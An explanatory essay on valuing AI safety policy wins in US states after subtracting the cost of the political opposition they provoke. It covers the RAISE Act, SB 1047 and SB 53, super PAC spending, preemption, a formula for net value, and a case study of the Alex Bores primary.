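# Subtracting the cost of provoked opposition from the value of AI safety policy wins

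## Why a policy win can have a cost

Advocates of AI safety policy try to persuade governments to adopt rules that make harm from AI less likely. In the United States they have succeeded mostly in the states, since Congress has not agreed on a national standard. Foundations and wealthy individuals pay for much of the work, and some try to estimate what a law would be worth before funding a campaign to pass it. Such an estimate should include the cost of the opposition the campaign provokes as well as the benefit of the law. A new rule, or a serious attempt at one, can prompt opponents to raise money, which they may use to repeal that rule or block the next one.

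According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the New York state legislature passed the RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models, in June 2025. In August, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political organization that opposes strict AI rules, with $100 million behind it (Fortune, 2025). A funder who had backed the campaign for the bill and put a value on it would need to decide how much to subtract for the opponents' money.

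The right amount to subtract is somewhere between zero and the full $100 million, depending on how much of that money the opponents would have raised anyway and on what the rest buys. Companies that expect a law to cost them money will predictably spend some to get rid of it, and an estimate of the law's consequences has to include such foreseeable reactions, even if the law isn't to blame for them. But the opponents pay the $100 million, and their spending hurts the funder's cause only so far as it changes which rules exist.

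### How funders usually value advocacy

Advocates for a bill help legislators draft the text, find expert witnesses, answer companies' objections, and press the governor to sign. None of this guarantees a law, so estimators usually value the work by how much it changes the bill's chance of passing. They estimate that chance with and without the campaign, then multiply the difference by what the law would be worth. As a hypothetical example, if a campaign raises the chance from 30 to 40 percent and the law would avert $200 million worth of harm, the campaign is worth $20 million.

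Both inputs are uncertain. Nobody observes the odds that a bill would have had without its campaign, and the law's worth depends on a judgment about how much danger there is and how much of it the rule removes. The method itself is mostly sound, but estimators tend to assume, when they fill in "worth if passed," that the law will take effect as written and stay in force, and that everything else in AI policy will go on as before. Opponents can make either assumption false, by getting the law repealed or by leaving it alone and using their new organization to defeat other bills in other states.

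A **policy win** is a rule that advocates wanted and a government adopted. **Counter-mobilization** is opponents' organized response to a win or an attempt at one. An industry as large as AI would spend some money on politics even with no safety law in prospect, so **induced spending** is only the part that would not have happened without the win or the campaign for it. The **backlash term** is the amount the estimator subtracts for the damage that counter-mobilization is expected to do to the rules themselves.

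A campaign for a bill can provoke opposition before the bill becomes law, and even if it never does. Leading the Future's backers announced it after New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act but four months before the governor signed it, so if the act provoked them at all, it did so before it became law. Estimators usually treat a failed campaign as achieving nothing and losing only the money the funder spent. Once they account for backlash, the result can be worse than that if the opponents stay organized after winning.

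### Four state bills

California's SB 1047, the best-known failure, would have required developers of large AI models and the firms that supply their computing power to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and would have created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, but he agreed with its author that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

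Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they apply recognized safety standards, creates a channel for reporting critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law builds on an expert report that Newsom called for in the year of the veto, and in his veto message he credited SB 1047 with enlarging the debate about AI's dangers. A failed bill can evidently have lasting benefits, and an estimate that subtracts for the opposition it provoked should include them.

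New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, by contrast, regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a part in important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes how the state replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026. Someone who worries chiefly about catastrophes might have given the act a low value to begin with, but its history is still relevant because opponents of a consumer law and opponents of a catastrophe law have much the same tools.

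### Lobbying, super PACs and the two networks

Lobbying is direct persuasion of officials already in office. A company's representatives meet legislators or the governor's staff and argue against a bill or for changes to it. Electoral spending influences who gets into office, and it often goes through a **super PAC**, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains that such a committee may not donate to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns. In practice, it mostly buys advertisements.

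Leading the Future is a network of federal and state super PACs and nonprofits that work on legislation. Its first supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, according to the launch statement in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). It backs candidates of both parties. One of its nonprofits, Build American AI, runs advertisements about legislation instead of candidates and does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Counting only what super PACs disclose will therefore understate the opposition.

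Public First, the network opposing Leading the Future, centers on a nonprofit called Public First Action, which has ties to three committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic is a large contributor, and Leading the Future's leaders portray the network as a competitor's tool. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs it, rejects that and points to earlier money from nongovernmental organizations. Newsday (2026) reports that the founders created the Public First committee explicitly to counter Leading the Future. The opponents' money therefore prompted others to put up money in defense of the rules, and anyone who counts only the opponents' money will overstate the backlash.

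The two networks opposed each other in a June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future paid for advertisements against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and one of the RAISE Act's two sponsors, while groups with Anthropic funding supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also supported the RAISE Act, so the seat did not pass to an opponent of the law. If the spending did harm from the advocates' point of view, it did so by deterring other lawmakers from trying to regulate the industry, as Bores warned it would.

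That sort of harm is hard to measure because a legislator who quietly decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record of the decision. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories that November. This is some reason to think that legislators will fear the PACs less in future, but it does not show how many bills legislators had already held back out of caution.

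### How a rule comes undone

A **reversal** is the repeal of an adopted rule, its replacement by a much weaker one, or its preemption. **Preemption** means that a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. Opponents have to win repeal or replacement one state at a time. Preemption would gain them far more, since a single act of Congress could override the California and New York laws together.

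In March 2026 the White House published a framework that asks Congress for such an act. According to Foley & Lardner's *White House Unveils Framework for Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety but lose the power to regulate AI development. The act would nullify laws like the RAISE Act. Three months later, Newsday found little movement in Washington toward passing it.

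Federal officials can also pressure states without a new statute. President Trump signed an executive order to do this in December 2025, a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), the order told agencies to clarify where existing federal law overrides state rules, and to make federal funding conditional on a state's compliance with federal AI policy. A state might well repeal a law to keep its grants, and the repeal would be recorded as the state's action even though federal pressure led to it.

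Opponents can get much of what they want without reversing a law. Colorado delayed the start of its AI Act from February to the end of June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer while its replacement was on the way (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026). During such delays, a law stays on the books but protects nobody, except perhaps people whom companies protect in anticipation of it. An estimator should subtract this lost protection from the law's value even if the law survives.

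Weakening before adoption can look like a later reversal. Hochul first proposed replacing the entire RAISE bill with the exact wording of California's law, and legislators bargained some stronger provisions back in, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They struck that bargain before she signed the bill in December, and the first version was never going to take effect, so advocates got a smaller win. The amendment she signed in March 2026, in the text published by the New York State Senate, repeals the article of law she had signed in December and replaces it with a new one. Treating this as a large win followed by a reversal would risk counting the same loss twice, once in the lower value of the final law and again in the backlash term.

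### Whose gains and losses

The accounting takes the standpoint of someone who thinks these rules reduce risk, and who therefore counts the RAISE Act as a gain and the money against it as a threat. Many people reject that premise. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047 and said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's lead in AI (CalChamber, 2024). In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) reports the industry's broader argument that fifty different state regimes would slow development and give China an advantage.

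Anyone who believes this will give the rules a negative value and see the same spending as a legitimate, lawful defense against bad laws. On that view, repeal is a benefit, and a campaign that provokes enough opposition to kill its own bill unintentionally benefits the public. How much spending a law provokes and how often such spending ends in repeal are empirical questions, so an opponent of the rules could accept an advocate's estimates of both and change only the sign of the values.

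Leading the Future says that it supports AI regulation and that Congress should take the lead. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, promised a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The group fought the original RAISE bill but accepted the modified version. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) instead describe its position as preemption of state laws without an equivalent federal standard.

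Even a committed advocate's estimate depends on which description is right. If Congress overrode the state laws with a federal rule at least as strong, advocates would lose little and might come out ahead, since the rule would cover the whole country. They would lose all the remaining value of those laws if Congress overrode them without a replacement. Lawyers would call both outcomes preemption, so an estimator who counts every preemption as a loss of the full value of the state laws it removes will overstate the loss from opposition.

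## A formula for the net value of a win

In the earlier example, a campaign was worth $20 million because it raised the chance of passing a $200 million law by 10 percentage points. To subtract the cost of opposition, an estimator first has to divide the $200 million by year, because a law that protects people for ten years is worth more than one the legislature repeals after two.

Let Δp be the increase in the chance of passage, v the value of one year with the law in force, and T the number of years the estimate covers. If v is $20 million and T is ten years, a law that is sure to survive is worth v·T, or $200 million. A campaign that raises the chance of passage by 10 percentage points is then worth Δp·v·T, or $20 million. T should cover only the years in which the rule would matter. That may be less time than the rule stays on the books, because AI could change so much in ten years that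 a rule written in 2026 no longer covers anything dangerous.

### Expected years in force

The reversal rate, h, is the chance per year of a reversal while the rule is still in force. If h is the same every year, the chance that the law survives for t years is e^(−ht). Adding up that chance over the whole horizon (integrating it from 0 to T) gives the expected number of years in force:

D(h) = (1 − e^(−hT)) / h

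When h is close to zero, D is close to T. Suppose that without induced opposition the rate, h0, would be 3 percent a year. Over ten years, hT is 0.3, the law has a 74 percent chance of lasting to the end, and D is 0.259/0.03, or 8.64 years. Now suppose that induced opposition adds Δh, 5 percentage points, which raises the rate to 8 percent. The chance of lasting ten years falls to 45 percent, and D falls to 0.551/0.08, or 6.88 years. The opposition shortens the law's expected life by 1.76 years, or about a fifth.

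The loss from opposition should be measured against the 8.64 years the law would be expected to last under ordinary repeal, not against the full ten. Using ten would blame the opposition for 3.12 lost years, though the law would have lost 1.36 of them anyway. The same 5-point rise in the annual repeal rate removes 11 percent of the expected years over a five-year horizon and 34 percent over twenty years, so someone who expects the decisive period for AI to come soon has less to fear from slow repeal.

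Laws often take effect some time after they are signed, as the RAISE Act does, and opponents can attack them in the meantime. If the ten years are counted from signature and the first year brings no protection, the 6.88 years of protection fall to 5.92.

The law might also have passed later without this campaign. Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of research on state referendums, treats this as a separate question from repeal, and an estimate needs to account for both. California adopted SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, so a defeat may only postpone a rule. If a defeated bill has a 5 percent chance of passing in each later year, the state would on average have had the rule for about 2.1 of the ten years anyway. The simplest correction is to subtract those 2.1 years from D, so that the win adds about 4.8 years to the rule's life instead of 6.9.

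The right v depends on T. Funders usually credit a policy win with about five extra years, which Freitas-Groff considers far too few. A commenter on Freitas-Groff's post replied that people who assume a short period often also assume a high yearly benefit, so lengthening the period without lowering the benefit would overstate the value of the win.

### Other rules, and costs that come either way

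F is the value of the other safety rules, existing and future, that the same opponents could attack, and q is how much the opposition provoked by the win lowers the chance of getting or keeping those rules. If F is $500 million and q is 5 percentage points, the win reduces the expected value of the other rules by $25 million. If the opposition is so clumsy that it helps the cause, q is negative and the term becomes a gain.

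Little of the evidence on repeal is relevant to q. Freitas-Groff looked for backlash after referendums and found suggestive evidence of a small amount, but tracked only later outcomes for the same policy. That research can show whether a ban on battery cages leads to a ban on other cages, but not whether it makes other animal welfare laws easier or harder to pass.

Two more costs arise whether or not the bill passes. C is the cost of the campaign, and B is the cost of the opposition that the campaign provokes even if the bill fails. B includes both the damage that opponents do to other rules and the extra money that allies spend to hold them off. Economists have made a similar adjustment for public projects. *Normative Implications of Political Decision-Making for Benefit-Cost Analysis* examines whether a project's expected value is large enough to cover its political costs, since those costs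 are entirely wasted if the proposal fails.

The full formula for the net value, N, is then:

N = Δp·[v·D(h0 + Δh) − q·F] − B − C

The bracket contains all the effects of the law being on the books. The bill had some chance of passing without the campaign, with the same benefits and backlash, so the estimator multiplies the whole bracket by the campaign's increase in the bill's chance of passing, not by its total chance. If opponents would fight harder against a law won by a large campaign than against the same law passed quietly, the difference belongs in B.

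With B at $3 million and C at $2 million, the running example goes as follows.

| What the estimate allows for | Expression | Value of the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A law certain to last ten years | Δp·v·T | $20.0 million |
| Ordinary repeal | Δp·v·D(h0) | $17.3 million |
| Repeal with induced opposition | Δp·v·D(h0 + Δh) | $13.8 million |
| Damage to other rules | Δp·[v·D(h0 + Δh) − q·F] | $11.3 million |
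| Costs that come either way | Δp·[v·D(h0 + Δh) − q·F] − B − C | $6.3 million |

Most of these inputs are invented, and the later evidence will suggest better ones. Of the $13.7 million difference between $20 million and $6.3 million, ordinary repeal accounts for $2.7 million, the campaign's own cost for $2 million, and the backlash term for $9 million.

### Putting the terms in one unit

Every term in the formula must be in the same unit. If v and F are in dollars of harm averted, B and C must be too. A dollar of a funder's money is seldom worth exactly a dollar of averted harm, so spending should be valued by what the money would have done elsewhere. If the funder's next-best grant averts $5 of harm per dollar, a campaign that costs $400,000 in cash enters the formula as $2 million.

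The formula converts allies' defensive spending into harm at the rate at which that money would otherwise have averted it. The rate might be high for a foundation that takes the money from safety research, and zero for an AI company that would have spent it on marketing. Opponents' spending needs no conversion because it affects the net value only through Δh, q and B.

A funder can also work in units of risk. If it would pay $100 million to lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, then the campaign's $400,000 cost is equivalent to 0.00004 points. In these units, v should be the number of points by which a year of the law lowers the risk.

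### When the total is negative

D(h) cannot fall below zero, however quickly opponents get rid of a law. If the legislature repeals it the day after it takes effect, the state is back where it started. Reversal alone can therefore shrink the value of a win towards zero but can't make it negative, so a campaign can backfire only through another term in the formula.

The costs B and C can make N negative on their own when the bill is unlikely to pass, because the funder pays them in full but can expect only a fraction of the bracket's value. Harm to other rules can also make N negative. If q in the example were 20 points, that harm would be $100 million and N would be about −$1.2 million, even though the law's own expected benefit would still be $138 million.

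A reversal can also leave the law weaker than it was before the win, most likely through preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the override as covering laws related to AI development. Such a law could stop states from enforcing rules they had not yet written when the fight began.

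Suppose that every reversal took this form and that none would have happened without the law. In the example, an average of 3.12 of the ten years come after the reversal. The bar would have to do about $44 million of harm in each of those years, more than twice what a year of the law is worth, to cancel the good the law did before the reversal. The estimator can include this harm in q·F, which already includes the value of future rules, and should then leave it out everywhere else.

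A temporary override calls for a correction in the other direction, because D treats every reversal as permanent. If a state law were overridden for three years, starting two years after it took effect, and the state kept it on the books, the law would lose three of its ten years, but the formula would count eight as lost.

### Two ways to subtract too much

Historical repeal rates overstate h0 because some past repeals were the work of opponents whom the laws had provoked. Adding the full Δh to a historical rate therefore counts ordinary opposition twice. If the historical rate is 3 percent and 1 point of it came from provoked opposition, then h0 is 2 percent. A law that provokes enough opposition to add 5 points has a rate of 7 percent, rather than the 8 percent found by adding 5 to 3, and its expected time in force is 7.19 years. For a law that provokes no more opposition than most, the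 historical rate already includes Δh, so nothing should be added.

With preemption, a larger mistake is to blame one law for a federal effort that many laws provoked. The federal government has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, and not only those about catastrophic risk. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). That a privacy group has so much at stake suggests that safety laws are only part of the motive for preemption.

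Suppose four states have passed safety laws, the chance of preemption is 30 percent, and a fifth law would raise it to 35 percent. With $500 million of other rules at stake, the 5-point increase adds $25 million of expected loss. An estimator who attributed the whole 35 percent to the fifth law would subtract $175 million, more than the law's own value of $138 million, and would conclude that the win was harmful. If estimators treated the other four laws the same way, they would subtract a total of $875 million for an expected loss of $175 million.

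Comparing the value of the world with and without each law does not always divide the blame sensibly, either. Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that this comparison, the standard definition of an actor's impact, can mislead when several actors share an outcome. If any one of the five laws would have set off the same federal drive, removing one changes nothing, so the comparison assigns none of the loss to any of them. If the drive needed all five, the comparison assigns the entire loss to each.

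The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging each law's added effect over every order in which the five could have passed. EA Forum's *Shapley values* notes that the resulting shares add up to the total and that equal contributors get equal shares. Each of five similar laws would get a $35 million share. This is a fair way to judge past campaigns, but a funder deciding whether to back the fifth law should use the $25 million, because its decision can't undo the other four.

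### If the reversal rate changes over time

The formula for D assumes a constant reversal rate, but real rates change. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) studied US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. The conventional view, which the paper traces to the economist Anthony Downs, was that agencies become safer as they age. Carpenter and Lewis reasoned that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs, so the risk of closure should not simply fall with age, and their data supported this. Among the referendum policies that Freitas-Groff followed, the effect of a win faded much more slowly after the first few decades. Agencies differ from rules, but neither study supports a constant rate.

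Assuming a constant rate of risk causes a moderate error over ten years. Suppose a law has the same 45 percent chance of surviving to the end as in the example, but the risk varies over time. If the annual rate is 20 percent for the first two years and 5 percent for the next eight, the law's expected time in force is 6.07 years. If the two high-risk years come last, it is 7.70 years. The constant rate gives 6.88 years, so the timing changes the result by about 12 percent in either direction.

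How long the opposition lasts matters more. Political spending tends to rise and fall with elections, and donors lose interest. If the extra 5 percentage points apply only for the first three years and the rate then returns to 3 percent, D is 7.63 years, and the opposition reduces it by one year instead of 1.76. An estimator who has reason to think a super PAC will close after one or two elections should apply Δh only to the years before then.

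### Counteractive lobbying

The terms Δh, q and B rest on the assumption that opponents spend partly because advocates do. Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) formalized this idea in *Counteractive Lobbying*, arguing that groups sometimes lobby only to undo a rival's influence. In their model, two groups with opposite aims decide whether to lobby a legislator. Neither group lobbies a legislator whose position is unlikely to change. The closer a legislator is to being undecided, the more both groups lobby, one to win the legislator over and the other to keep a wavering ally.

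*Competitive Lobbying for a Legislator's Vote* (1997), a comment that corrected errors in the pair's earlier work, strengthened the point. Often only one group lobbies, typically the one that starts at a disadvantage, and the favored group usually joins in only to counteract it. If that carries over to AI, an industry with no safety law to worry about can stay fairly quiet until advocates start lobbying for one. Once a law passes, the roles reverse, and its opponents have the stronger reason to lobby first.

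Hall and Deardorff (2006) dispute the model in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, arguing that lobbyists concentrate on their firm allies and seldom approach undecided legislators. They see lobbying as a subsidy of information and labor that lets friendly legislators do more of what they already wanted to do. If they are right, opponents would spend mostly on legislators who already want to repeal a safety law, and that spending would depend less on what advocates had just said to undecided legislators.

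The clearest evidence that groups respond to each other comes from the US Supreme Court, where outside groups file public briefs in support of one side. *Counteractive Lobbying in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Solowiej and Collins, 2009) found strong support for counteraction in cases from 1953 to 2001. *The Dynamics of Interest Representation at the U.S. Supreme Court* (Hansford, 2011) used the order of events from 1946 to 2006 to get closer to cause and effect. It found that when one side filed more briefs, the other filed more in the next term and in later ones. Hansford concedes that studies outside the Court have had mixed results and that courts may encourage this kind of response. The finding also may not carry over to super PACs, which cost far more than briefs.

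Groups respond to the government as well as to each other. Leech, La Pira, Semanko and colleagues (2005), in *Drawing Lobbyists*, analyzed more than 45,000 federal lobbying registrations from 1996 to 2000 and found that groups became active largely because the government was already active on their issue. Much of the AI industry's spending may therefore be a response to officials' current attention to AI, which no single campaign created. Induced spending may also differ between states, so a figure for California may not hold in New York. Cameron and de Figueiredo, in *Informational Lobbying and Counter-lobbying over Budgets*, modeled how spending should vary with the legislature's partisan leaning and with which party can propose or veto, and they found the predicted patterns among 590 firms and unions in 12 states.

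If each side responds to the other's spending, the first campaign's cost grows with each round. Suppose opponents spend 50 cents for every dollar that advocates spend, and allies spend 50 cents for every dollar from opponents. One dollar of campaigning then draws about 67 cents from opponents and 33 cents from allies in total. The allies' 33 cents belong in B, converted at the allies' rate.

Counteraction also affects Δp. Two well-funded sides that cancel each other out will both look ineffective. This may be one reason why *Informational Lobbying*, a review that ends with a proposal for altruistic lobbying, holds with 80 percent confidence that well-resourced groups are generally no more likely than others to get the policies they want. If Δp is estimated from the record of real campaigns, it already reflects opponents' efforts to defeat the bill. Δh, q and B then cover only what opponents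 do to this law after it passes, or to other rules.

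## A published estimate that allowed for opposition, and what happened

In October 2025 Eric Neyman, who writes about political donations for people worried about AI, published an estimate that included a figure for the opponents' response. He was valuing donations to a candidate rather than a campaign for a bill. The candidate, RAISE Act sponsor Alex Bores, announced on October 20 that he would run for Congress in New York's 12th district. Neyman modeled only the Democratic primary because its winner was almost certain to win the seat.

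He gave Bores a 20 percent chance of winning. He estimated that raising that chance by one percentage point would take about $85,000 in donations on the day of the announcement, or about $105,000 later in the year. He thought there was a 50 percent chance that the true cost on announcement day was between $40,000 and $170,000.

### From dollars to votes to risk

In Neyman's model, an extra donation buys votes, and the votes matter only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly. Neyman first made a rough estimate, assuming that the gap between the top two candidates was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a gap under one point. He multiplied this by two-thirds, the chance that Bores would be one of the top two, and by one-half, the chance that he would be the one behind, and got a 1 in 90 chance that Bores would lose by less than a point. A more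 detailed simulation gave 1.45 percent. With 90,000 votes expected, 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point, so he settled on a 1.6 percent chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.

Neyman started from a rule of thumb that a vote costs $100 in a typical primary, and tripled it because New York advertising is expensive and the race would be well funded. A thousand votes would then cost $300,000, or about $190,000 per percentage point of Bores's chance of winning. But early money also helps a candidate win endorsements, since politicians and unions prefer to back someone who looks viable, so Neyman counted a dollar given on launch day as worth 2.5 given later. That lowered the cost per point to $75,000, and allowing for the opponents' response raised it to about $85,000.

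He then estimated how much a Bores victory would reduce existential risk, the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He judged that this risk would be about 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He attributed perhaps 10 percent of that difference to Congress, and thought Bores might make Congress 2 percent better. Neyman doubled the product because Bores might also do good outside Congress, for instance as a cabinet secretary. The result is a reduction of 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000.

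Together, the two halves imply that donors could reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points for about $4 million to $5 million. The second half is much weaker than the first, and Neyman acknowledged that it depended on his own views about AI. Election results and advertising prices can partly check the cost of a vote, but nothing comparable exists to check how much one member improves Congress.

### The allowance for the super PAC

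Neyman thought it 80 percent likely that Leading the Future would attack Bores even if Bores raised very little. That risk was already part of why Bores's chances were only 20 percent. The allowance covered only the extra spending that extra donations would provoke.

He estimated how the super PAC would respond to an extra $1 million raised on launch day. If it was going to attack anyway, it might spend $300,000 more. There was also a 5 percent chance that the donations would draw it into a race it would otherwise have ignored, where it would spend about $2 million. He put the expected response at $340,000, or 34 cents for each dollar donated. He counted a super PAC's dollar as a quarter as effective as an early donor's, because it does less to attract endorsements and a super PAC can't coordinate with a campaign. That reduces the value of a donation by 8.5 percent.

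The 8.5 percent figure was a little high because money spent against Bores could not be spent against someone else. But a defeat for Bores would make the super PAC look powerful, which was a reason to raise the figure. Neyman rounded up to 10 percent.

In the formula for a policy win, this would reduce Δp, the amount by which the campaign improves the odds. The remark about looking powerful concerns what other politicians will do after the race, so it belongs in q. Neyman combined both effects into one percentage discount on votes.

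The size of the discount for opposition made almost no difference to Neyman's advice. At the earlier example's rate of $100 million for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, a victory would be worth $200 million. Each percentage point added to Bores's chances would then be worth $2 million, against a cost of $75,000 before the discount. Opponents would have had to cancel 96 percent of a donation's effect to make it not worth the money. If Neyman overestimated the value of a victory by a factor of 20, however, each point would be worth only $100,000, and canceling 25 percent of the effect would be enough.

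### Dickens's check

The following month, Michael Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic spot check*, rebuilt the model in Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. He agreed with the model's structure and replaced most of its seven inputs with ranges. His 50 percent interval was $36,000 to $380,000 per point. He calculated that Neyman's figures implied about $49,000 to $210,000 for donations made in 2025 after launch day.

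Most of the extra width came from uncertainty about the cost of a vote. In a quick search of the literature, Dickens found an estimate by Bombardini and Trebbi of $145 per vote, based on elections from 1990 to 2000, and a campaign mail experiment by Gerber that implied an implausibly low cost. He concluded that $300 was reasonable for New York, but he made the top of his 50 percent range ten times the bottom.

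Dickens thought the 10 percent allowance for opposition was too low. He considered it quite likely that money for Bores would draw money against him. He had no evidence for a better number, so he kept a range centered on 10 percent, which means his check doesn't independently support that figure. He called both the allowance and the multiplier for early money "completely made up", and ranked them as the most important inputs after the cost of a vote.

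Super PACs can advertise for or against particular candidates, and Leading the Future attacked Bores that way. Neyman thought they could not, which was one of his reasons for discounting the opponents' money. If a super PAC's dollar is worth as much as a dollar donated late, it is worth 40 percent of a launch-day dollar, not 25 percent. The 34 cents that Neyman expected opponents to spend in response to each dollar donated would then cancel about 14 percent of the donation's value.

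### The April 2026 update

By the next spring, Leading the Future had declared Bores its top target and spent about $2.5 million on advertisements attacking him. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman (2026) raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30 percent, in line with the betting odds on prediction markets. He thought the attacks had helped Bores by bringing him favorable national coverage as the man AI billionaires were trying to stop.

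Each dollar now achieved less, though. A $3,500 donation would gain about five votes, compared with about 12 in the October estimate, and would raise Bores's chances by a little over 0.01 percentage points. Each percentage point would therefore cost somewhat under $350,000, roughly four times as much as on launch day. Donations could no longer impress potential endorsers, because the last fundraising report before the primary had closed. Heavier spending by outside groups and Neyman's growing doubts about campaign spending together cut the estimated value of a donation by a factor of about 2.5, while the closeness of the race raised it by a factor of about 1.5.

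Opposition can evidently improve a candidate's chances while making each further donation less useful. Neyman's October allowance for opposition included neither effect. Neyman assumed that opponents' advertisements would take votes away from Bores, and kept the price of a vote the same however much money entered the race.

Neyman also doubted that Leading the Future was mainly trying to reduce Bores's chances. Bores was likely to lose anyway, and the group could take the credit and frighten other politicians whether or not its advertisements had worked. Neyman therefore valued a victory more highly than he had in October. He gave no new figure for the opponents' response to donations.

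### The result and the money

Bores lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, 35.0 percent to 39.1 percent, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. The unofficial count in PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) was almost identical, with Jack Schlossberg a distant third. Lasher had the support of Governor Hochul and retiring congressman Jerry Nadler, and $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

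Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against Bores through a subsidiary called Think Big. Published totals for spending on his side range from about $13 million to more than $19 million. Sledge found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million for or against him, which leaves about $13.1 million for Public First. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) gives a higher figure for just Public First's Democratic committee, the Jobs and Democracy PAC. City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) give the larger totals, which include other donors' committees.

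| Source | Spending for Bores | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | about $13.1 million | Public First's network, after subtracting Think Big's $8.15 million |
| Transformer | $15.03 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC only |
| City & State | about $18 million | Anthropic-linked super PACs and one funded by Chris Larsen, from Politico's count |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | Super PACs favoring AI safety, including Public First's |
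| AInauten | $19.26 million | PACs it describes as linked to Anthropic, without listing them |

Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million, and his committee was called You Can Push Back. Two smaller committees also supported Bores. In early June, Transformer reported about $580,000 for Dream NYC, and Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance on a single day that month. Adding these three amounts to the Jobs and Democracy PAC's $15.03 million gives about $19.4 million, so the highest totals probably count all or nearly all of these committees. The gap between $13.1 million and $15.03 million is harder to explain, since both figures should cover the same network.

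Some of this money was a reaction to the attacks. A week before the vote, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported Larsen's statement that his decision "resulted directly" from threats to make examples of candidates who favor regulation. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* also describes the groups linked to Anthropic as responding to the campaign against Bores. Public First Action's organizers told Axios that anger at such attacks had increased their fundraising overall.

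Anyone valuing the RAISE Act should therefore count part of the allies' spending in B. By December 1, the Jobs and Democracy PAC had put about four-fifths of its election spending for the cycle into this one losing race. Neyman's estimates did not include allies' spending, and a donor deciding whether to give $3,500 had little need to count it.

### Whether 10 percent was too low

Bores's defeat is weak evidence about what his chances were. Shortly before the vote, prediction markets gave him 41 percent, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective charity. A forecast of 20 percent implies an 80 percent chance of a loss, and the markets' forecast implies 59 percent, so his loss should shift the odds between the two forecasts by a factor of only about 1.4.

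The vote shares are more informative. In October, Neyman's central guess was 35 percent for Lasher and 25 percent for Bores, and Bores did 10 points better than expected. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of the seat (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

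Calvin's side had an interest in portraying the attacks as a blunder, and their effect on the race can't be separated from that of the $13 million to $19 million spent supporting Bores. Polls from the campaign don't settle whether the attacks were a blunder. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* (2026) reported that each network had a poll in March, and only Public First's showed Bores ahead.

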